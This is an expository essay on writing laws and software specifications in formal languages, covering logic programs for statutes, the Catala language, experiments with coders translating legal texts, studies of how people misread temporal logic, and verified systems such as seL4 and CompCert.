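The University of Barcelona called the result "infallible software". The team proved that the library's code meets its specification, which includes a chosen convention for counting time. Joosten's slides give the timestamp of 10:20:00 on 11 February 2022 as 1,644,574,827, which counts 27 leap seconds. In ordinary Unix time the same moment is 1,644,574,800. If a tachograph writes the Unix number and the library reads it by its own convention, the result is 10:19:33. Both programs would be working correctly, and the proof would still hold. Whoever connects them has to convert one convention into the other.

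The library also doesn't determine which week a Sunday-night drive belongs to. The list of requirements for approved legal software in Joosten's slides ends with the question of whether the formal specification is the intended one.

### British nationality as a logic program

Attempts to write statutes in logic are much older than the work on tachographs. The best known is from 1986, when Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London turned a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into a logic program, a set of rules of the form "this holds if these conditions hold". Under the Act's first section, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if a parent was, at the time of the birth, either a British citizen or settled in the country. As a rule, this becomes:

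> *X* is a British citizen **if** *X* was born in the UK, **and** the birth took place after the Act took effect, **and** *X* had a parent who was then a British citizen or settled in the UK.

To decide whether a child is a citizen, the program looks for a rule with that conclusion and then tries to establish each of the rule's conditions. A condition such as the parent's citizenship may depend on another rule. The program asks the user for facts that no rule supplies. It can then list the rules and facts it used, which is closer to a legal justification than the unexplained "false" that the tachograph formula returns.

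The next subsection of the Act concerns newborn babies found abandoned in the country. The law treats them as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". This provision suits logic programs, which commonly treat a statement as false if they can't prove it. The same default would be harmful elsewhere. If the file contains no proof that a mother was settled in the country, the program treats her as not settled, although the document may be missing. The person who writes the rules has to decide who bears the burden of proof for each condition.

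Other parts of the Act require an applicant to be "of good character". A logic program can only take this as a fact that its user enters, so an official still has to decide whether the applicant's character is good. The program then applies the other rules precisely, but its result depends on the official's opinion.

### Merigoux's specification problem

In *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (2022), Merigoux, a researcher at the French institute Inria, treats all such systems as cases of a general difficulty in computer science called the specification problem. People usually describe what a program should do in natural language, and the programmer has to express it in the form a programming language allows. In a program that applies a statute, the statute is the specification.

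Merigoux divides the ambiguities in statutes by how hard they are to repair. Some come from grammar, like the bank's clause about minors and visitors without identification, and redrafting a sentence removes them. Others come from how articles fit together, such as when two of them give different amounts for the same quantity, and legislators can repair these too. The hardest to repair are terms that the law leaves open on purpose. In court, a defendant can argue for one reading of such a term until a judge decides. Merigoux compares someone who uses an official program to a defendant who may use only the prosecutor's readings, since the program already contains them.

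Most organisations check such programs with test cases, for which lawyers work out the right answer by hand. Lawyers find this natural because it resembles applying the law to a client's situation. But they can't test every combination of inputs. Even thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations of answers, and the French income tax program has several thousand input variables. The lawyers also have to guess where the program might go wrong without being able to read it.

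Merigoux and his colleagues designed the programming language Catala so that lawyers could read laws translated into code. The law and the code are in the same document, with each article directly above the lines that implement it, and a lawyer and a programmer go through it together. In Merigoux's example, they are working on a social benefit, and the programmer has assumed that every child belongs to one household. The lawyer asks about children whose separated parents share custody. They look for the provision that covers this, change the code, and look for the next case it gets wrong.

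The language also follows the usual structure of statutes, which state a general rule and then its exceptions. Article 6(1), for example, sets a limit of nine hours, then allows ten hours twice a week. In an ordinary programming language, a programmer often has to merge an exception from a distant article into the main rule, and a lawyer can then no longer compare the code with the statute line by line.

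When Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko published Catala in 2021, they reported that translating the French family benefits had uncovered a bug in the official implementation. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024), by Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, presents a tool that searches a program for calculations whose result depends on how an ambiguous date is resolved. For example, one month after 31 January could be the last day of February or a day in early March, and software libraries differ on this. The tool found several such calculations in a Catala version of the French housing benefit rules. As with the tachographs, it can identify the line where the law needs a decision but cannot make that decision.

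Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko wrote a new compiler for M, the French tax authority's own language, and tested it against the authority's private test cases. They reported in 2021 that the authority was moving its production system to the new compiler. The compiler made the tax program easier to maintain and analyse, but it translates whatever the authority's programmers wrote, including any misreading of tax law.

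### Putting the purpose into the statute

Tax law specifies how to calculate a result, but other laws specify only what properties the result must have. For example, French law requires universities to admit a minimum percentage of students with state scholarships, and the designers of Parcoursup, the national admissions system, built that percentage into their algorithm. Another group of researchers tried to prove that the code matched the published description of the algorithm, but Merigoux reports that technical difficulties kept them from finishing.

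Merigoux suggests that legislatures combine the two kinds of provision by first stating what a calculation should achieve and then giving the calculation, so that somebody could prove that the calculation achieves it. Under one article of the French social security code, family benefits depend on a household's income and its number of dependent children. Another article contains the formula, and a computer can check that the formula uses both.

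This would move part of the legislature's intent from the debates into the text, so that the formula could be proved to satisfy it. How much this helps depends on how much the first article states. A formula that reduced the benefit with each additional child would also "depend on" the number of children, so the proof would succeed. To exclude such a formula, the legislature would have to write that the benefit never falls when a family has another child. Members of parliament could probably agree on that sentence more easily than they could check the formula.

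Merigoux proposes a special court that would rule on imaginary cases to answer questions that the text leaves open. Every year, tax officials have to program new provisions before any judge has interpreted them, so civil servants settle the doubtful points in private. They could instead submit a list of invented taxpayers to the court, which would publish its answers. A later ruling on a real taxpayer would take precedence. The drive across Sunday midnight would be a good first case because the question is narrow, programmers need an answer, and the court could rule without waiting for an accident or a fine.

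### Who pays when the software fails

The people who write a contract are easier to consult than a legislature, and they can agree on a formula before anything goes wrong. But Clack (2021), in *Languages for Smart and Computable Contracts*, warns that technically correct code may still depart from the agreement. For example, a program may calculate and collect every payment correctly but omit the extra days that the contract allows a late payer.

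*Liability Issues in Software Engineering* (2011) describes a different use of formal language in contracts. In a French project involving the computer scientist Daniel Le Métayer, along with lawyers and other computer scientists, formulas determined which company would pay if the software failed, without requiring anyone to prove that it worked.

The example is a mobile phone with which people sign documents. One company supplies the phone, including its display and operating system, another the signature application, and a third the smart card that checks the owner's PIN and produces the signature. A shop sends a document, the application passes it to the display, and the owner approves it by entering the PIN. Each document has a unique number, and the phone keeps a log of the messages between its parts. The three companies agree on a function:

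Liability(claim, log, document number) = the companies that must pay

The owner may claim to have seen a different document from the one the shop received, or to have seen no document. For the first claim, the function checks the log to see whether the two documents differ. If they don't, no company pays. If they do, the application's maker pays if the application changed the document, and otherwise the phone company pays. For the second claim, if the log shows that the owner saw no document, the card's maker pays if the card accepted a wrong PIN, and otherwise the phone company pays.

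Suppose the shop's order is for ten chairs, the application sends "one chair" to the display, and the owner approves it. The application then returns a signed order for ten. The log contains both messages, so the function names the application's maker. If the application had sent "ten chairs" and the operating system had garbled the message on its way to the display, the function would name the phone company.

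The companies settle this division by negotiation, not by mathematics, and the phone company might accept most of the risk because it earns most of the money. They write the agreement as a formula so that they need not argue about its wording after an expensive failure. They can leave everything else in ordinary language, and *Liability Issues in Software Engineering* says that formalising all liabilities would be neither possible nor desirable. A judge can still set aside a limit on liability if the company that benefits from it was grossly negligent, and consumers have protections that a contract between three companies can't remove.

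This arrangement uses formal language to make law more precise, and relies on the law to influence the software. A company that knows it will pay for a particular error has a reason to prevent it, whether by proof, testing or hiring better programmers. The arrangement only works if the log is reliable, so the project's researchers also studied where to keep it, because the companies may not trust a log on a device that one of them controls.

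Even an accurate log records only part of what happened. For the first claim, the formula uses the message that reached the display as evidence of what the owner saw. If the application sends an order for 10 chairs but a fault in the display drops the zero, the owner sees an order for 1. The log contains the right document at every step, so the function rejects a truthful claim and no company pays. The owner would then have to convince a court that the screen was wrong, even though the log shows no error.

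## Experiments with people who write and read formal rules

Some researchers have given the same legal text to several people and compared the programs they wrote, because a single translation does not show which features of the code come from the law and which from the translator. Others have tested whether people can tell what a finished formula permits, as an official would have to before approving it.

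### One drive, many tickets

Speeding seems an easy offence to automate. It is a strict-liability offence, as Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* explains, so the driver's reasons make no difference and a program only has to compare the car's speed with the limit. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti asked 52 programmers to write programs that issued mock speeding tickets, using a car's recorded speed on an hour-long commute and a set of realistic speed limits.

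According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, and had two weeks. One group had to apply the letter of the law and another its intent. A third group received a spoken briefing and a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

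For the same drive, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The written specification reduced the differences between the programs but did not eliminate them.

A hypothetical drive shows how the numbers came to differ so much. Suppose the sensor takes a reading every second. The car exceeds the limit by 5 miles an hour for a minute, drops back to the limit for one second, then exceeds it by 5 again for another minute. A program that counts every reading over the limit as an offence issues 120 tickets. One that counts each unbroken stretch as an offence issues two, and one that ignores short interruptions issues one. Ars Technica notes that most police officers allow drivers a tolerance of 5 to 10 miles an hour. A program that does the same issues no tickets.

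All these programmers would agree on whether a given reading exceeds the limit. They differ on how many offences to count in two minutes of speeding, a question that hardly arises when an officer takes one reading and writes one ticket. So even a rule as clear as "90 km/h" can leave questions open when a machine that records continuously replaces the officer. The specification that narrowed the programmers' differences was in English. It helped because somebody had settled the open questions before the programmers began, which a formal notation would not have done.

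The programmers had no legal training, and no driver was going to contest their tickets. A police force would surely notice a program that issued a ticket every second, but it would be less likely to notice one that counted a single second at the limit as the end of an offence.

### Three coders and the Copyright Act

In *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2021) reported the first results of an experiment with people who did have legal training. Three research assistants encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act in Turnip, a language with symbols for obligations, permissions and exceptions. A coder first defines "atoms", which are mostly true-or-false statements such as "the work is a computer program", and then combines them into if–then rules.

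In the first week, each coder worked alone on the exceptions that allow people to use a work for purposes such as research, parody or news reporting. In the second week, they worked on other sections, about what copyright includes and how people infringe it. The three began that week with a two-hour meeting, where they agreed on a list of atoms, and then worked alone again.

The researchers measured agreement between two coders by dividing the number of items both had written by the average number of items per coder. They did this once with the files as submitted and again after cleaning them up, which included standardising capital letters and tenses and removing words such as "the".

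| Average similarity | Week 1, no meeting | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, cleaned up | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, cleaned up | 16.85% | 38.72% |

These figures exaggerate the disagreement about the law. In the first week the clean-up alone raised the similarity of atoms from 4 to 40 per cent, so many of the differences were in how the coders wrote the same idea. Coders can also write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or split it into "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". The two versions always give the same result but do not match when compared as text.

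The effect of the meeting is also hard to judge. The coders had just drawn up a common list of atoms, so they were bound to share more atoms afterwards. There were only three coders, and they encoded different sections in the second week than in the first.

Some differences did concern the law. One coder made "research or study" a single atom while another separated the two, and an Australian court has considered them separately. Another provision lists matters to which "regard shall be had" when deciding whether a use is fair. One of the three coders encoded these matters as plain statements, which dropped the obligation to consider them.

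Three coders who share a misreading would also score 100 per cent for agreement, so a high score doesn't show that their code is accurate. If coders settle the terms together, their code is easier to combine, but they lose some of the protection against mistakes that they would get from translating independently.

### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy statute

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, chose a legal excerpt that was partly clear and partly open to interpretation. Bankruptcy in the United States can release people from their debts, but the excerpt listed three exceptions: debts arising from fraud and similar wrongs, domestic support such as child support, and student loans, unless repaying the loan would cause "undue hardship". Each team had up to five hours, including a short warm-up task, to build a web page that asked users about their situation and told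 them whether the excerpt applied to them.

Nineteen computer scientists and six law students took part. Five of the computer scientists worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student.

Courts agree that each debt has to be considered separately. Someone who owes both child support and a student loan must pay the child support but may still be released from the loan. Only two of the fifteen tools handled such combinations correctly. Some tools stopped asking questions once the user mentioned child support, so a user who also had a student loan would never learn that it might be cancelled. Several teams without a law student thought that people could escape a debt for fraud by taking out a student loan. One participant said this didn't "seem right", but thought it was what the text said.

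Many of the computer scientists had misunderstood the statute, though it was not ambiguous on the points they got wrong. Their programs did what they intended, so formal notation was not the main difficulty. The law students said nothing false about the law when they discussed it directly, but their instructions often left out what to do about a second debt. One drew a flowchart that ended as soon as the user reported a debt for fraud. When another law student pointed out that the tool skipped a question, the programmer replied that any problem must be in the outline he had been given, and the team left the tool unchanged.

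"Undue hardship" was different because American courts use two tests for it. Most use the Brunner test, which requires debtors to show that they cannot maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Other courts use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances.

None of the nine teams without a law student recognised that the phrase "undue hardship" was open to interpretation. Six copied it into a question and left users to decide whether it applied to them. Two used a definition from disability law that concerns employers, and one left hardship out, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to cancel. Three of these teams found the Brunner standard in their research but did not use it.

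All six mixed teams recognised the problem. One told users to consult a lawyer. The other five made the courts' tests stricter by adapting them to suit a computer. Many of the law students replaced the "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, about 30,000 dollars a year for a family of four. Under that rule a family of four earning 31,000 dollars fails automatically, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above the line. The new rule is more precise in that it has a single meaning, but it differs from the one the courts apply.

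The participants did not notice their errors. Fifteen of the nineteen computer scientists would have let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases, but none of the law students would. Sixteen of the computer scientists and four of the law students found their tools acceptable for advising the public.

Escher and colleagues conclude that adding a legal expert did not lower the error rate. The sample is too small to establish this, since one of six mixed teams and one of nine others built a correct tool. They also warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and long schedules. The participants were mostly students, with a few hours to finish and no experience of legal software. Few of the law students helped much with testing, although a single test case with two debts would have exposed many of the faulty tools. In the one mixed team that succeeded, the law student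 kept returning to the statute with the programmer and learned enough about the code to write the instructions as a sequence of if–else statements. Their collaboration was closer to the joint work on a shared text that *Catala* (2021) recommends than to the other teams' strict division of labour.

### "Until" and other traps

Experiments on temporal logic do not involve laws. Each formula has one mathematical meaning, so a reader's mistakes cannot be the result of ambiguous legislation.

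*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) is a two-year study of how people read and write linear temporal logic, the language of the formula **G** (request → **F** answer). It was prompted by a research talk in which a roboticist introduced the logic with a mistake that neither he nor his audience noticed. The researchers used answers from 90 students at an American university to find questions that people often got wrong, then gave some of those questions to three more groups. Participants translated formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. They also judged whether a formula was true of a given sequence of states, such as red, green and blue lights on a panel going on and off.

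| Participants | Wrong when translating formulas into English | Wrong when translating English into formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used the logic | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing was harder than reading in all three groups. The most common mistake in writing was leaving out "always". Without its **G**, the formula about requests requires an answer only to a request made at the first moment, so a system that ignored all later requests would satisfy it.

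In reading, the word "until" caused the most trouble. Take the rule "the licence stays suspended until the driver pays the fine", written as:

suspended **U** paid

In English, a driver who never pays remains suspended, and nobody has broken the rule. But in linear temporal logic, **U** also requires that its second part eventually become true, so the formula is false if the driver never pays. Half of the 57 students overlooked this requirement, as did nine of the eleven who reasoned aloud and two of the researchers. The mistake could seriously undermine a proof, because an engineer who included this formula among the assumptions about the world would also be assuming that every driver pays.

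Another task was to write "the red light is on in exactly one state, but not necessarily the first". Seventeen people, including two researchers in formal methods, made the same mistake, typically writing a formula that says:

**F** (red *and*, from the next state on, never red)

If the light goes on, off, on and then off for good, the formula is true, because the second flash fits the description. These participants had assumed that **F** refers to the first time the light is on, but it can refer to any time the light is on. A correct version says that the light is off until a state in which it is on, and that it is off in every state after that.

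Replacing symbols with English words can create new errors. The students used a language in which `after` means "in the next state" and applies to a single statement. Some wrote `Red after (not Red)`, as one might in English. The language accepted this because it inserted an "and" between adjacent statements, which gave the formula a different meaning from the English. After hearing of the problem, the board of the related language Alloy agreed to make such formulas syntax errors, so that a computer can reject them.

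Greenman and colleagues point out that all the students took the same course at one university, and that none had a tool to try out their formulas. A tool would catch some mistakes, but not those where the program and the formula were wrong in the same way. The formulas were also very short, and longer ones may well cause other errors.

### Will the blue team always win?

An official who approves a specification has to judge every sequence of events it permits, not just one. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this kind of judgment with signal temporal logic, which adds measurements and time limits to temporal logic. For example, the logic can express that a car's speed stays below 90 for the next ten seconds.

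The 62 participants included members of the general public and of formal methods research groups. Each saw 30 positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting a red player. Each position came with a specification for blue's moves. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could meet it.

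Suppose a specification says that blue must be at the flag at some time and at home at some time. If blue starts at home, it has already met the second condition, so it can walk to the flag and stay there. A reader may miss this and approve the specification because they picture blue fetching the flag and returning.

On average, participants answered 45 per cent of the questions correctly. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they did well on valid specifications but were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. They reanalysed the data of Greenman and colleagues and found a similar pattern, in which people had more trouble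 recognising that a sequence violated a formula than recognising that it satisfied one.

Each participant saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Most preferred the text, but their scores did not differ significantly between formats, so unfamiliar symbols cannot fully explain their mistakes. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 who rated themselves as familiar with these methods were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

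Older studies cited by Siu and colleagues also found errors among trained readers. In the 1990s, Vinter and colleagues tested computer scientists who knew the specification language Z. The participants often applied the habits of everyday language to formulas, especially when the formulas mentioned real things. For example, a reader who sees the word "vehicle" in a park gate's specification might think of cars and forget that the formula covers anything motorized that weighs more than 20 kilograms.

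These experiments don't show that statutes are easier to check, because neither included a comparison group that was asked what an ordinary English rule permitted. Such a group might have been just as likely to miss the blue player who stays at the flag. The game was also new to everyone, and a wrong answer cost a participant only 67 cents. But the results count against the claim that people can readily understand a specification because it is formal. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers that made claims of this kind about temporal logic, and none had tested them on people other than its authors.

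### Checking a formula by example

Siu and colleagues propose, among other remedies, showing readers examples of behaviour alongside the specification. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that does this. Its developers were translating dangerous traffic situations from a standard for automated driving into signal temporal logic. The user types a formula, and the tool constructs a signal that satisfies it, such as a record of how two cars move. If the signal isn't what the user had in mind, the user changes the formula and tries again.

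The developers found that this helped even people who know logic well, including themselves. This finding comes from their own experience rather than a controlled comparison, so it is still unknown how many errors such a tool would prevent.

The choice of examples matters because people readily approve what they see. A tool that shows only records satisfying "suspended **U** paid" will show only drivers who pay, and few users would notice that drivers who never pay are missing. To find them, the user has to ask for records that violate the formula, for instance by entering its negation. The tool could then show a driver who never pays and stays suspended, and the user would see that the formula wrongly excludes this case. Greenman and colleagues likewise suspect that some of their participants would have avoided mistakes if the questions had asked for one sequence that satisfies the formula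 and one that doesn't.

Examples help less when the formula omits the detail that matters. For the park gate, a tool could construct an object that has a motor and weighs 31 kilograms, and report that the gate shuts it out. The official would still have to realise that the object might be a wheelchair.

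## Working systems that were specified or verified

Participants in these experiments had minutes or hours to get a formula right, whereas the best-known verified programs took years of work, with a proof assistant checking every step. These programs therefore show what formal specifications can do under good conditions.

### A kernel proved down to its machine code

An operating system's kernel has full control over the hardware, so an error in it can damage anything else on the machine. A microkernel keeps the kernel small by leaving jobs such as running the keyboard or the disk to ordinary programs. The microkernel seL4, developed in Sydney, had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code when its first proof was finished in 2009, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it.

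Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe a chain of proofs that connects four versions of the kernel:

1. The abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, but not how.
2. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. The team generated it from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
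3. The C code does the same work faster. Programmers wrote it by hand.
4. The machine code is what the compiler makes of the C code.

Each proof shows that a version can do only what the version above it allows. If the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and a malformed request from another program cannot subvert it.

Klein and colleagues raise the objection that such a proof shows only that the kernel has no more bugs than its specification. They responded by proving security properties of the specification. One of these concerns a policy *p*, which lists the other parts of the system that each part may read from, write to or send messages to. If no part has more authority than *p* grants it before a request to the kernel, none will have more afterwards. Each request preserves this condition, like the invariant in Hoare's division program, so an untrusted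 program can never acquire rights that *p* denies it. But somebody has to write *p*, and the theorem does not cover some policies, such as one that lets a part of the system pass its own rights to another.

The proof of confidentiality revealed several channels through which information could leak, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. Klein and colleagues don't count these as defects, because whoever sets up the system can close them. The proof's assumptions specify what the set-up must exclude, which users would otherwise have had to discover themselves.

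Other assumptions concern the machine. The team did not verify the assembly code, the handling of the processor's caches, or the 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and it assumed that the hardware works. The original proof also assumed that the compiler was correct. The team later replaced that assumption with a tool that compares the machine code with the C code, function by function. In 2014 the tool succeeded for a moderately optimised build, apart from some functions that needed separate checking. For the faster build that people normally used, it succeeded for only 214 of 266 functions.

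On one circuit board, the team kept seeing interrupts (signals a device sends to get the processor's attention) that the kernel had switched off. The formal model ruled these out, which implied that the code for handling them could never run, and a programmer who trusted the model would delete that code. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues had feared that proofs would lead designers to remove safeguards in this way. Klein and colleagues reply that one can add the fault to the model and prove that the kernel raises an alarm, though somebody has to notice the fault first.

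### The price of the proof and of changing it

Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took 20.5, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could use. The proof had 200,000 lines for 7,500 lines of verified C code, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. Klein and colleagues estimate that a second kernel of this kind would take 8 person-years including the proof, about twice what a standard formula predicts for writing one with no assurance.

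The team estimates the cost at 362 dollars per line of code, and at 127 dollars for a repeat. It cites a rule of thumb of 1,000 dollars per line for certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security. Even the highest level doesn't require a formal link between the design and the code. Proof is cheaper on these figures, but they set the team's estimate of its own costs against a rule of thumb, and most software never goes through such a certification.

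The team found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 through testing and student projects before the main proof of that code began, and 144 through the proof itself. Most of the 144 were typos, misreadings of the specification or code that someone had forgotten to update. In one case, the hardware used the number 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but a line of code checked for zero. Many of these bugs could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. More testing would have caught some of them, so the figures don't measure how much better proof is than testing.

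Changing the program also means updating its proof. The effort depends less on how many lines change than on how many of the kernel's invariants the change affects. The team proved more than 150 of these invariants.

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A new request that combines several existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
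| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months to design and write | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| A single-use permission to reply to a message | Less than 5 per cent of the code | About 1 person-year |

The last of these looked small, but it required the kernel to create and delete permissions at times when the existing proof assumed it would not. Klein and colleagues note, however, that verification removes one common reason for changing a program, fixing bugs in the implementation.

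### A compiler and an authorisation language

CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, was developed in France under Xavier Leroy and verified in Rocq. Its main theorem is that the compiled version of any program CompCert accepts behaves as the source code prescribes, provided that CompCert's definition of C determines the program's behaviour. A program that reads past the end of a list has no defined behaviour, so the theorem does not cover it.

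CompCert's definition of C matters as much as its proof. The C standard leaves the result of an oversized sum of signed integers undefined, which allows other compilers to remove the bank's check for oversized deposits. CompCert's developers chose to define such sums as wrapping round, so the compiled program keeps the check, as the programmer expects.

Leroy reported in 2009 that the CompCert compiler had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. About 14 per cent of those lines were the compiler itself and 76 per cent were proof, or roughly five lines of proof for each line of compiler. Bernardi and colleagues report that CompCert allowed Airbus to cut the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12 per cent. Makers of flight software often leave compiler optimisations off because they can't easily check how these change the code, and a proof gives them a reason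 to turn some of them on.

Amazon used a less laborious method for Cedar, a language in which companies write rules about who may do what in their applications. For example, a hospital could permit doctors to read patients' records but forbid anyone to read the records of patients who have objected. Cedar allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. The developers proved in Lean that a model of Cedar behaves this way. The proofs don't cover the Rust program that customers use, so the developers test it by giving it and the model the same randomly generated rules and requests and looking for differences.

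In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) reported finding four bugs through work on the proofs and another 21 through random testing. Random testing can miss a case that a proof about the Rust program would cover, but it lets programmers change and speed up the program without repairing a proof each time. Neither method would reveal that the hospital had forgotten to include its rule about patients who object.

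### Looking for bugs in verified software

The developers of these systems reported most of the figures so far. Independent researchers have also gone looking for errors in verified software.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their output. If one version's output differed from the others, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. The team tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert.

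Six of the CompCert bugs were in its front end, which was unverified at the time. One made the compiled program treat −1 as 4,294,967,295, and therefore as greater than 1. Two more came from CompCert's description of a processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. As a result, the compiler could produce an invalid instruction, though a later tool rejected it. The researchers also found a few crashes. In about six years of processor time, they found no wrong translation by the verified part of the compiler, but every other compiler they tested had errors in the corresponding part. Leroy later extended the proof to cover some of the code where the bugs had been.

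In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months studying the research prototypes IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of the same data on several computers so that the service survives if one fails. They found 16 bugs by reading the code, writing tests, and using a tool that loses, duplicates and reorders messages, as a real network may.

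| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | A check in an example program for Chapar tested a condition that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool used by IronFleet accepted any program, even a false one, if the prover had crashed |

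The tool in the last row read the verifier's output only as far as the line giving the number of errors. When the prover crashed, that line still showed zero and the crash appeared only in a later message, so the tool missed it. The mathematical part of the verifier was sound, but the guarantee failed because of a few lines of ordinary code around it.

The other specification bug is disputed. If a cash machine gets no answer from the bank's computer, it must resend the request, and the computer must then recognise the duplicate or the customer pays twice. IronFleet recognised duplicates, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission. They had set out to prove "linearizability", which, as they understood it, did not include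 handling each request exactly once. So two groups of specialists disagreed about what a technical term covered, although the formula had only one meaning.

None of the bugs were in the protocols that the three teams had verified, even though such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. One bug, though, was in a function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code, which ran out of memory when a computer that had missed more than 500,000 requests tried to catch up. The function computed the right list, but nobody had proved anything about how much memory it needed.

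Fonseca and colleagues also read a year of bug reports on four unverified systems in practical use and classified 555 bugs, of which 12 were in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because these systems are larger and have many more users. Jones (2017) objected on a mailing list that even the contrast in protocol bugs proves little, since the fair question is which method produces the most reliable software for the same money. Neither study tested that, but both support the narrower conclusion that errors became rare inside the verified code and persisted at its edges.

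More recent reports fit this pattern. The AI-assisted attack on lean-zip in 2026 exposed two bugs, both outside the verified code. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by the software testing company Antithesis, covers programs that implement a formally specified protocol but have not been proved to do so correctly. Antithesis credits the specification with preventing a great many bugs, but notes that the finished code is only as sound as its programmers' assumptions.

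### Standards that engineers write in prose

Most protocols for exchanging data between computers are specified in English, with diagrams and examples. *It Takes a Village* (Basin, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when a specification's diagrams and examples conflict. The 1981 standard for TCP, which carries much of the internet's traffic, includes a diagram of how two computers open a connection. In one situation, the diagram shows a computer sending only an ACK signal, but an example nine pages later shows it sending both SYN and ACK. Programmers followed the example, and a correction to the diagram appeared in 1989.

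Formal models have exposed more serious errors. Chord, a method for keeping a changing set of computers connected in a ring, became famous through a paper that claimed "provable correctness". Pamela Zave, a co-author of *It Takes a Village*, described Chord in a formal language and had a computer check it. She found that the method could fail under the paper's own assumptions. Its inventors had claimed that seven properties would always hold, but each could be violated. De Millo and colleagues had relied on readers to find errors in proofs, but many readers had missed these, and the paper had meanwhile won an award for its lasting influence. Zave then corrected the method and proved that her version works.

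Another group modelled the 5G procedure by which a phone and its home network agree on a key. They found a flaw that would have let an attacker charge one customer's usage to another, and the standards body fixed it. Most of the effort, several person-months, went into working out what the standard meant, and writing the model afterwards took relatively little time.

These standards are often vague on purpose, because companies want to compete on details and find it easier to agree on a loose text. Basin and colleagues argue that this is no obstacle, since a formal specification can explicitly leave a matter open. But this works only when the parties know what they are leaving open. If two companies accept a sentence because each reads it in its own favour, formalizing it would force them to have the argument they had avoided. As with the legislature and Article 6(1), that may be worth doing,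 but it can also prevent them from agreeing.

A partial specification can still be useful. For QUIC, a newer protocol, researchers wrote formal rules for some of the messages, then automatically generated random messages that obeyed the rules, including kinds that no existing program sends. When a program mishandled a message, either the program was wrong or the rules allowed too much, and people had to decide which. The tests exposed many errors in the programs and some in drafts of the standard.

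### Where the PDF format ends

The software company Galois worked for several years on a formal description of the PDF format in a project of DARPA, the American military's research agency, together with the association that maintains the PDF standard. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds says he is proud of the work, but admits that the description neither matches what real PDF readers do nor defines what they should do. It has these gaps even though PDF looks like an easy case for a complete specification, with a well-maintained standard and many programs that read the format.

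The difficulty comes from documents that break the standard in small ways. If one won't open, people tend to blame the PDF reader, not the program that produced the file. Every PDF reader therefore repairs faulty documents, and each does so a little differently. If a file's listed page count is three but it contains four pages, one reader might show three and another four, and users of each would be satisfied. In a large collection of PDF files, Dodds and his colleagues could classify some as good because they followed the standard closely and some as bad because somebody had built them for an attack, but they couldn't classify the majority.

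Dodds concludes that no precise and coherent specification can be written for PDF, or for most software. Taken literally, that is too strong. A specification could describe exactly what one particular PDF reader does, or require readers to reject every file that departs from the standard. Both would be precise, but the first would make all other readers wrong, and the second would leave people unable to open many of their own documents. PDF lacks a specification that its users would accept, and a formal language can't provide that. A legislature could impose a specification, but it would be accountable for the documents that no longer open.

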